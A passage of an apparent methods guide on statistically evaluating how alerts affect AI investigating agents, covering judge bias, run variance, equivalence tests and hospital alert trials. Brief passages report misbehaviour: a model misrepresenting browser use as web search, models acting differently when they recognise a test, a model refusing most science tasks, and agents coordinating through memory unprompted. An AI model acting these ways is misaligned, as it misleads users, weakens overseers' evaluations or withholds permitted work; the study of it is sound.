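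The most dependable check is to have reviewers assess both reports in a random sample of cases without knowing which arm produced each report. Li suggests about 40 cases as a rough minimum for this kind of paired audit. Experts sometimes disagree, so some cases need two reviewers. In a set of web-agent runs that Li analysed, two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the 84 runs they both assessed.

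The web-agent results also suggest that judges may be least reliable in the cases that determine the net benefit, where only one agent fails. Judges wrongly accepted 21.8% of the failures in those cases, compared with 13.0% when both agents failed. A judge's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it measures the difference between two arms.

A judge can also give very consistent answers that depend on how the operator set it up. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, stored 1,100 steps from an agent that answered medical questions. An evaluator model scored how strongly it favored the correct answer before and after each step, and the difference showed whether the step had helped. They scored the steps using the stored material alone, then with a model-written commentary added. The two methods differed on whether a step helped or harmed in 48.3% of comparisons, but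 repeating the same method changed that verdict in only 0.3%.

The commentary seems to have been part of the problem. In a follow-up, the commentary included claims of support for at least one specific answer in 97 of 100 cases before the agent had retrieved any evidence. These claims could raise the starting score and make later evidence seem less useful. Telling the commentary's author to use only explicit evidence removed them and made the average effect of successful searches positive again. The study used one agent and 100 questions, so the 48.3% may not apply elsewhere. An operator can run the same check by judging a sample of stored reports under two sets of instructions and seeing whether the favored arm changes.

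### When nobody knows the correct answer

In many real investigations, nobody knows the correct answer. The operator can still measure how often the assistance changes the agent's conclusion, and whether it moves the agent toward the conclusion it suggests. These measurements can show that the assistance influences the agent, but not that it helps. If alerts make an agent choose "stolen credentials" more often, the agent may be using good information or following a bad detection system. Greater agreement among the assisted runs doesn't show that the assistance helps either, because a false alert can also make runs agree.

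The number of changes limits how much the assistance could have helped or harmed. If the conclusion changed in 12 of 100 runs, the agent's accuracy across all 100 can't have risen or fallen by more than 12 percentage points, whatever the correct answers are.

It also shows which cases need correct answers. When both arms choose the same verdict from a fixed list, both are right or both are wrong, so the case can't affect the net benefit. In the 100-case example, where 40 conclusions changed, investigators would need correct answers for only those 40 cases to calculate the net change in accuracy. To measure the agent's overall accuracy, they would also need to investigate at least some of the other 60.

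## Separating the effect from run-to-run variation

Some of the conclusions that differ between the arms would also have differed between two runs with identical inputs. In the 100-case example, the agent reached a different conclusion with assistance in 40 cases. With only one run per arm, as in Tannenbaum's study, nobody can tell how many of those 40 conclusions would also have changed in a second blind run.

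### Why identical runs reach different conclusions

Most of the variation usually comes from randomly sampling words. Rounding can still make runs differ at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable word, because a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

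The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server may batch a request with other users' requests, and that the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. An operator who does all the blind runs at night and all the assisted runs during the day could therefore be running the two arms under different conditions. Alternating between blind and assisted runs avoids this.

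A rounding difference can change which word a model picks when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The team tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of chips and in batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a short maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same on every set-up. On a larger set of maths problems, the standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was about 1 point.

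In an agent, a small early difference can grow because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten for each set-up on each of 500 tasks. Two runs of one model at temperature 0, both asked to make the same change to the Django web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. One continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. One pair of runs can't prove that the wording decided the outcome, but across the experiment runs typically split within the first 1% of their length.

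The overall scores showed little of this variation. When the whole benchmark was repeated, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Yet one agent, which solved 34.4% of tasks on average, solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% every time. On about 37% of tasks, then, five identical attempts would include both successes and failures.

Repeated runs of an investigating agent often first diverge when the agent chooses what to look up. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) traced differences between repeated runs of a company's document-search system and found that most began when the system planned its retrieval, although the proportions may depend on the similarity thresholds used to classify the differences. The server agent could likewise reasonably start with any of several searches, and the one it happens to choose may determine whether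 it ever sees the backup schedule.

### AI analysts with the same data

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much conclusions can vary when the evidence is frozen. Each AI agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The agent then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. The three hypotheses concerned red cards and skin tone in soccer, the effect of AI help on programming time, and television news and political views. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

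On the television question, the estimates in these valid runs ranged from negative to positive. The agents made different but defensible choices about the analysis, such as how many other variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years. The runs also used four models and five personas (instructions about the attitude the analyst should take), so the range reflects more than run-to-run variation.

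The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. But the prompt for the confirmation-seeking persona instructed the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means, which is a much stronger push than an alert. Telling the agent to expect the hypothesis to be true rather than false is a closer parallel to an alert, and it made a modest difference.

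When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the soccer data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. An operator can probably also reduce run-to-run variation by prescribing the steps of an investigation. But the experiment then measures the effect of an alert on an agent that follows those steps, which may be smaller than the effect on an agent that chooses its own.

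### Subtracting the disagreement within each arm

Suppose a version of the server case has only two possible conclusions. The agent answers "stolen credentials" with probability 0.6 in the blind arm and 0.9 in the assisted arm. Two independent runs disagree if one gives that answer and the other doesn't:

- two blind runs: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48
- a blind and an assisted run: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42
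- two assisted runs: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The alert raised the probability of "stolen credentials" by 30 percentage points. It also made the agent more consistent, which reduced the number of flips between the arms. An operator who counted only those flips would wrongly say that the alert changed 42% of conclusions. An operator who also compared pairs of blind runs would find that they disagreed more often (48%), and might wrongly decide that the alert had no effect.

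The correct baseline is the average disagreement within the two arms, here (0.48 + 0.18)/2 = 0.33. The disagreement between the arms exceeds it by 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, which is the square of 0.3. To see why, let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities in the blind and assisted arms:

between arms = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

average within arms = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

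difference = p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁ = (p₁ − p₀)²

With more than two conclusions, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared shifts. In the original four-conclusion table, the shifts were 35, −25, 0 and −10 points, so the result is ½(0.1225 + 0.0625 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.0975. In that table too, two blind runs disagree more often (65%) than a blind run and an assisted run do (59.5%).

The subtraction requires at least two runs per arm. It is better than squaring the difference between the observed shares, because chance differences inflate the square. With five runs per arm in the two-conclusion case, the square would average about 0.156 instead of 0.09.

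On a single case with few runs, the estimate is very noisy and may even be negative, so it is most useful as an average over many cases. Because squares have no sign, effects in opposite directions do not cancel, and the average comes to

average squared effect = (average effect)² + variance of the effects across cases

Suppose the operator finds an average effect of 0.10 and an average squared effect of 0.05. The variance of the effects is then 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and their standard deviation is 0.20. The alert must therefore affect some cases much more than others.

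### Adding cases or adding runs

This variance also determines how precisely an experiment can measure the average effect. On each case, the operator does K runs per arm and subtracts the share of blind runs that reach the conclusion of interest from the share of assisted runs that do. Across cases, this difference has a variance of

τ² + (v₀ + v₁)/K

where τ² is the variance of the true effects, and v₀ and v₁ are the average variances between runs of the same case in the blind and assisted arms. For a yes-or-no outcome, each of these is half the rate at which two runs in that arm disagree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same division for agents' scores. Extra runs shrink only the part that comes from inconsistency on the same task.

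With N cases, the 95% interval for the average effect is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √{[τ² + (v₀ + v₁)/K] / N}

Suppose the average effect is 0.10, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the variance within each arm is 0.2, so two runs of the same case in the same arm disagree 40% of the time.

| Cases | Runs per arm on each case | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.10 ± 0.130 |
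| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.10 ± 0.068 |
| 250 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.10 ± 0.061 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 ± 0.058 |

With 200 runs, the operator couldn't rule out that the alert has no effect on average. Dividing 1,000 runs in any of the three ways would settle that. More cases always give a narrower interval for the same number of runs, because they average out both the random variation and the differences between cases. With only 100 cases, even unlimited runs couldn't narrow the interval below about ±0.04.

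Running 250 cases twice per arm is usually better than running 500 cases once per arm. It estimates the average nearly as precisely, and the second run lets the operator calculate the disagreement within each arm. Without repeats, the interval for the average is still valid, but the operator can't tell how much of the variation between cases is random.

More runs per case make sense when cases are expensive, for instance because someone has to rebuild the logs and establish the true cause. If preparing a case costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per arm is

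K = √[c(v₀ + v₁) / (2τ²)]

With the numbers above, this is √(5c), so the operator should do five runs per arm if a case costs as much as five runs, and ten if it costs as much as 20.

The balance between more runs and more cases depends on how much the effect differs between cases. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI agent set-ups on predicting how laboratory experiments would rank. Across nine of them, 49% of the variance in scores came from particular set-ups doing better or worse on particular tasks, and only 20% from run-to-run variation. Five times as many runs per task would narrow the interval for the difference between two such set-ups by only about 12%, while five times as many tasks would narrow it by 55%. These set-ups used different models, though, and the effect of an alert may vary less between cases.

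Run-to-run variation can also be concentrated in a few cases. Tu and colleagues repeated one set-up five times on 29 tasks, and four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation. The operator can use a small pilot to find such cases and then give them extra runs in both arms, as long as every case still counts equally in the average.

An operator who wants to know the effect on one particular case has no choice but to add runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 0.6 to 0.9, the usual formula gives

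(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.24 + 0.09) / 0.3² ≈ 29 runs per arm

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents on a single task need similar numbers of runs, about 21 each to detect the benefit of a better model and 39 to 113 to tell different agents apart. The paper notes that a design with many tasks and few attempts instead measures how an agent does across a range of tasks.

### Resampling cases and families of cases

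Repeating runs on the same cases doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. If the operator did 5,000 blind and 5,000 assisted runs on 100 cases, an interval that accounted only for variation between runs would be about ±0.02. The correct interval for new cases of the same kind is about ±0.04, because another set of 100 cases would have a different average effect.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, gets this right without a formula for the variance:

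1. For each case, calculate the difference between the arms from all its runs.
2. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Each time the operator draws a case, they include all its runs from both arms. Tu and colleagues calculated their intervals this way. The method also works with one run of each model per state and arm, so Pakhomov and colleagues could give intervals for their notes and edits.

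Cases can also belong together. Ten alerts from the same intrusion, or five versions of one incident with different account names, form a family, and an alert that helps with one will probably help with the others. If families have m cases and the effects measured within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 families of five cases and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The interval of ±0.068 in the table widens to ±0.118, which no longer excludes zero, and the 100 cases carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The operator should therefore draw whole families in step 2. In the benchmark of Tu and colleagues, 15 of the 85 published papers supplied two tasks each, so drawing papers instead of tasks would be safer, though it would probably change little with so few pairs.

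Resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few cases or families. A *t*-test allows for this by requiring a larger effect relative to its uncertainty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks. It led by 0.300 on one task, so if the overall lead was a plain average, it did slightly worse than the other set-up across the remaining four. The experimenter then ran everything three times and averaged the repeats within each task. This gave a *t* value of 2.41, below the 2.776 required with five pairs. Counting the 15 repeats as independent pairs would have lowered the threshold to 2.145.

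### Shared random seeds

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program uses. Giving a blind run and an assisted run the same seed can make the comparison more precise, because the two runs then share some random variation, which cancels out.

In the two-conclusion case, suppose each run draws a number u between 0 and 1 and answers "stolen credentials" if u is below 0.6 in the blind arm or below 0.9 in the assisted arm. With shared seeds, the runs disagree only when u falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time, compared with 42% when the seeds are independent. Sharing seeds reduces the variance of the difference between two runs from 0.33 to 0.21 without changing the expected difference of 0.3.

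Real agents seldom gain this much, because the random draws no longer match once the two runs differ by a word. A seed also controls only those draws. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets users set a seed but warns that identical requests may still give slightly different outputs over time.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) aligned the randomness more carefully. An agent set up a simulated 5G network and reported on its performance. For each word, the sampler added a stored random number to each candidate's log probability and chose the highest total. The researchers then changed the user's request and reused the same numbers. They also had to use a second simulator to infer the network's randomness, such as the state of the radio signal. Their prediction of the network's throughput had an average error of 0.15, compared with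 0.28 for a fresh run of the whole system. The agent took only one action before it reported, so the method may work less well over a hundred steps. Frozen evidence makes the method easier to apply because stored logs have no hidden randomness to infer.

Shared seeds also invalidate the disagreement formula, which assumes that the runs are independent. In the example with u, the formula would give 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03 instead of 0.09. An operator who uses shared seeds should therefore calculate the disagreement between the arms only from pairs of runs with different seeds.

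Some serving software, including the SGLang system that LMSYS describes, can make a model's outputs fully repeatable. This helps with debugging, but five identical runs contain no more information than one. Disagreement within each arm would be zero, so the formula would attribute every flip to the alert, including flips that any harmless change to the prompt would have caused. Measuring how often the agent reaches each conclusion still requires runs with different seeds.

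### Plans fixed in advance

Because results vary from run to run, an operator who reruns a comparison until the alert seems to help, or reports only the best run, will eventually find an effect. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI agents make this easy because they can produce many defensible analyses of the same data with little effort.

Testing repeatedly as data come in can produce false findings even when the operator is honest. Suppose the alert has no effect, and the operator tests for one after every 100 cases and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes zero. With up to five checks, the chance of a false finding is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check.

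A plan written before the first run should state the main comparison, the conclusion or score to compare, the number of cases and runs, and when to stop. It should also say how to count runs that end without a conclusion, because the choice can reverse a result. In the study by Tu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks, nearly all of them in chemistry, biology and medicine. When the experimenters gave every missing answer the lowest possible score, the model averaged −0.329 and ranked second to last. When they left the refusals out, it averaged 0.491 and ranked first.

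If an alert about an attack makes the server agent refuse more often, comparing only the completed runs would compare different sets of cases. Filtering runs for quality has the same weakness. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona but 21% with the sceptical one. The simplest safeguard is to report all runs first, with refusals and failures as separate outcomes, and then any filtered results.

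The plan should also limit the number of comparisons. If an operator tests ten kinds of alert that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or below. The operator sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p* value above its threshold.

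Suppose four comparisons between arms give *p* values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.030 and 0.20. Their respective limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass and the third fails, although it would have counted as significant if it had been the only comparison.

The correction makes real differences harder to detect. Tu and colleagues compared 78 pairs of set-ups, and 17 differences remained significant after the correction. At its strictest level, a difference had to be about 1.5 times as large as in a single test to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting the smaller difference equally often would take about 2.3 times as many tasks. An operator who names one main comparison in advance, such as assisted against blind, can test it at the full 5% significance level and treat the other comparisons as leads to follow up.

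### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose an experiment with 100 cases and one run per arm gives an average effect of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.14. The data are compatible with an alert that spoils 12 conclusions in 100 and with one that corrects 14, so they don't show that the alert makes no difference.

Singh recommends testing the effect against a margin, which is called an equivalence test. The margin should be the largest average effect that would not matter in practice. If a change of less than 5 percentage points would not affect the company's decision to keep or remove the alerts, the margin is 0.05. The operator then tests two claims, that the effect is above −0.05 and that it is below 0.05. Each claim passes at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors inside that limit.

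| | 100 cases, 1 run per arm | 500 cases, 5 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard error | 0.066 | 0.0155 |
| Distance from −0.05, in standard errors | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Distance from 0.05, in standard errors | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Result | Inconclusive | Equivalent within 5 points |

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. In the larger experiment, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04.

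The same data can pass an equivalence test with one margin and fail it with another. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum reasoning effort on the same 100 tasks. Medium effort scored 0.022 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.074. The two settings are equivalent with a margin of 0.10, but the test is inconclusive with a margin of 0.05 because medium effort could be better by more than that. Maximum effort cost about five times as much on the same task. Someone deciding whether to pay for it needs only the lower end of the interval, which excludes a gain of more than 0.031 from the extra effort.

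Effects on individual cases can be large even when the average effect is inside the margin. In the larger invented experiment, the effects again have a standard deviation of 0.20. If they follow a bell curve, the alert shifts the probability of the conclusion by more than 20 percentage points in about a third of cases, up in some and down in others. The operator can detect this by comparing the disagreement within arms with the disagreement between them, which would give an average squared effect of about 0.04 even though the average effect is close to zero.

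## What results on frozen cases say about agents in use

Even a precise estimate from frozen cases applies only to similar cases, to the model tested, and to assistance that is right about as often as it was in the test. An operator usually wants to know what the assistance will do in live work, where several things may differ:

- The mix of cases may change.
- The alerts may be right more or less often.
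- The agent may be able to seek fresh evidence, for instance by asking the owner of an account about a login.
- People react to the agent's conclusions, which affects later cases.
- The operator may move to a later version of the model.
- The agent may have recognised the stored cases as a test and behaved differently.

### The mix of cases and the accuracy of the alerts

An operator who has measured the effect separately for each kind of case can adjust for a different mix. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each kind in live work, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the effects, then

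live effect = s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + …

Suppose alerts raise accuracy by 12 percentage points on suspicious logins and lower it by 4 on web-server errors. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the average effect is +4 points. If 20% of live cases are logins and the rest are web-server errors, the average effect is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8 points.

The accuracy of the alerts can be handled in the same way, by treating cases with right and wrong alerts as two kinds. Suppose a right alert raises the rate of correct conclusions by 20 points and a wrong one lowers it by 30. If a share r of the alerts is right, the net effect in points is

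20r − 30(1 − r) = 50r − 30

which is zero when r is 0.60.

| Alerts that are right | Gain from right alerts | Loss from wrong alerts | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 points | 3 points | +15 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 12 points | 0 |
| 40% | 8 points | 18 points | −10 points |

The average effect measured on a test set can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect in use, even if the experiment had no other flaw. Test sets probably tend to contain too many correct alerts, because operators often build them from confirmed incidents, where they know the answer. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, only 18% of the alerts came from attacks. With the hypothetical effects above, alerts that were correct 18% of the time would lower accuracy by 21 points.

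The operator should therefore report the two effects separately, which requires enough wrong alerts in the test, either real ones or ones from a false-hint arm. Anyone who knows how often the alerts are right in their own company can then calculate the net effect there. The share of alerts that are right is also uncertain. If investigators check 50 recent alerts and find that 33 were right, the estimate is 66%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 78%. The net effect could then be anywhere from −4 to +9 points, before counting the uncertainty in the 20-point and 30-point effects.

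### Fresh evidence, people's reactions and new models

Frozen evidence limits both arms, but it may limit one more than the other. A live agent that can message the owner of the backup account may quickly discover that an alert was false. An experiment without that option would exaggerate the harm from wrong alerts.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before they deal with customers. The simulation uses the real tool definitions, but tools that depend on changing records return invented responses in the right format. It caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank also evaluates the agents live, because the simulation does not perfectly reproduce real use.

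Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked predictions from stored conversations against live results at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the model's release, they counted the same kinds in live conversations. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" about 21 times as often as predicted (35.2 times per 100,000 responses rather than 1.7). In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

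To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on stored conversations from its own release. Any difference from its live results had to come from the artificial environment, not from a change in what users asked. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

They predicted rates of misbehavior rather than effects of assistance, but an operator can use the same check. Suppose the assisted agent is right on 74% of the old frozen cases, 69% of frozen copies of this month's cases, and 61% of this month's cases handled live. Of the 13-point drop, 5 points come from the change in cases and 8 from the difference between frozen and live cases. The check covers only the assisted agent, because a company that always sends alerts has no live results for a blind one.

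People's reactions to an agent are harder to store in a frozen case. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that users and language models influence each other over time, so a model changes the distribution of prompts it later receives. In the server example, security staff who see the agent confirm nearly every alert may stop adding their own observations to the case files, which would leave the agent with less evidence for catching false alerts.

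Simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used a language model to simulate customers in 67 past marketing experiments. The simulations consistently exaggerated the effects. Calibrating them with data from before each experiment removed much of the error, so simulated reactions may be useful for screening if the operator has real data for calibration.

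A new model version is the easiest change to handle, because the operator can rerun both arms on the same frozen cases. All of the cases are worth rerunning, since the ones where the agent's conclusion is easily swayed can differ from model to model.

### Agents that recognise a test

Recent models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The benchmark does not measure whether models recognise tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

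Test cases taken from real work are much harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a GPT-5.2 detector classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed real conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

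The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may also be aware of a test without saying so.

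Recognizing a test distorts the measured difference between the arms if it changes how the agent responds to assistance, but not if it changes both arms equally. An agent that suspects a test may treat an alert as a possible trap and check it more carefully. Suppose right alerts add 20 points in both settings, while wrong alerts subtract 30 in live use but only 10 in the frozen experiment. The experiment would put the break-even share of right alerts at 10/(20 + 10), or 33%, when the true figure for live use is 30/(20 + 30), or 60%. If half of the live alerts were right, the operator would expect an average gain of 5 points and get an average loss of 5.

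The operator can find out what gives the test away by putting ordinary cases from daily work into the frozen environment. If the agent recognises those as tests too, the environment is the cause, and the operator may be able to fix it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task itself, and notes that the second kind may be unavoidable when models rarely get that task in real use.

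### Withholding alerts at random

The live counterpart of a blind arm is a group of cases in which the system produces an alert but does not show it to the agent:

1. The detection system generates its alert in every case that meets its rule.
2. A random draw decides whether the agent receives it.
3. The system logs the alert's text and the result of the draw in both groups.
4. The agent investigates and acts as usual.
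5. Investigators later establish the correct conclusion without knowing the result of the draw.

The operator then compares all the cases assigned an alert with all those assigned none, even if a few alerts failed to arrive. Because the log also contains the withheld alerts, investigators can sort the cases in both groups by whether the alert was right or wrong, and estimate the effects of right and wrong alerts separately. They could not do this if the detection system were switched off in some cases.

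Each live case goes into only one group, so differences between cases no longer cancel out. Suppose about 60% of conclusions are correct and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. If a share w of alerts is withheld, the number of cases needed is about

N = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.24 / [w(1 − w) × 0.05²]

A trial that withholds half of the alerts needs about 3,000 cases, 1,500 of them without an alert. Withholding 10% leaves only about 840 cases without an alert, but the trial needs about 8,400 cases in total and takes nearly three times as long. With the variances from the earlier example and five runs per arm, about 380 frozen cases would be enough.

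### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Hospitals have run trials of this kind with human staff. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss, and many hospitals have software that alerts them to it. Mutter, Martin and colleagues, who described the design of one large trial, wrote that these alerts had spread without strong evidence that they helped.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of that trial, which included 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. When staff opened a patient's record, software checked the patient's blood tests. If the results met the criteria, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to one of two groups. For patients in the alert group, a warning appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the record. For the others, the software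 logged a "silent" alert without displaying it.

| | Alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Deaths within 14 days, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Deaths within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

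The alerts changed what staff did but showed no sign of benefiting patients overall. The relative risk for the main outcome was 1.02 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.13). If the evaluation had covered only the first two rows, the alerts would have seemed a modest success.

The last row is more worrying. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so the other four largely determined the average. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. They found no mechanism for the extra deaths and regard the finding as a hypothesis to test. If the finding is real, the overall result was badly misleading for non-teaching hospitals.

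A study of 64,512 patients compared death rates before and after a hospital system introduced a similar tool. Mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but the study was not randomised, so other improvements in care over the same period could explain the fall.

Other randomised trials have had similar results. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review, describes an earlier trial that found no difference in outcomes between 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in the control group. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in 2,208 adults. Care changed again, but outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no lower risk of death with alerts, though the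 injury progressed less often.

The content of an alert may matter. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports on a later trial by Wilson's team, in more than 5,000 patients taking drugs that could harm the kidneys. Staff who saw the alerts stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes.

### When it is acceptable to withhold a warning

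Withholding a useful warning can do harm. If the backup account's credentials really were stolen, a blind agent may leave the thief with access for longer. Much of the risk would fall on people whose data is on the server and who were never asked to accept it.

The kidney trial faced the same problem, because asking patients for consent would have told them their diagnosis and spoiled the control group. Wilson explains in The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021) that an ethics board can waive consent if the intervention doesn't infringe on patients' rights or welfare, the study would be infeasible with consent, and the risk is minimal. The team thought a purely informational alert obviously posed minimal risk, but they were no longer sure after the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson finds it strange that a hospital can use such alerts with almost no oversight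 but may be unable to study them rigorously.

Alerts may harm the assisted group, so sending every alert without testing is also risky. Randomisation is easiest to defend when results on frozen cases leave real doubt about whether the alerts help. If those results show a large benefit at every plausible rate of correct alerts, there is little reason to withhold any.

The operator can also reduce the risk by delaying alerts instead of discarding them. The agent first records a conclusion without the alert, and the system then releases the alert before anyone acts. This adds only a short delay, but it measures the alert's effect on the conclusion and not on what happens afterwards. Another option is to exempt the most serious alerts, though the results then apply only to the rest.

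Any trial also needs a rule for stopping early. In the kidney trial, the hospitals had guidelines to stop if a halfway analysis gave strong evidence of benefit (p ≤ 0.001) or somewhat weaker evidence of harm (p ≤ 0.005). That analysis combined all the hospitals and came before the two non-teaching hospitals had joined, so it could not have detected the problem at those two. An operator should check for harm throughout the trial and in each important group of cases.

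### Spillover through shared memory

Even if each case is randomly assigned, assistance can affect the unassisted group when agents share information. An agent that received an alert may save a note about the suspicious address, and an agent without one may read the note the next day. *DriftGuard* (2026), which compares replays that differ in a single memory, formally assumes that no such interference occurs. With frozen cases, the operator can prevent it by restoring the memory before each run. In live work, erasing the memory would change the agent under study.

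Spillover can occur even when agents aren't told to cooperate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had presented as shared, and they found and used each other's results within 20 steps. The paper recommends separate stores wherever sharing is not intended, and a record of who wrote each entry. Partial separation may not be enough. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a shared memory that reserved seven of ten preference slots for the current user, and some agents still applied other users' preferences.

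When the blind agents pick up information from alerts, the measured effect usually shrinks, as it does when information leaks into frozen evidence. Wilson and colleagues expected doctors to learn from the alerts and apply what they learned to patients in the control group, so they enrolled 20% more patients. If spillover removes a share λ of the effect, the sample needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ)², so 20% more patients make up for a loss of about 9%. The extra patients do not correct the estimate itself, which remains too small. The trial found no sign that the effect faded over time.

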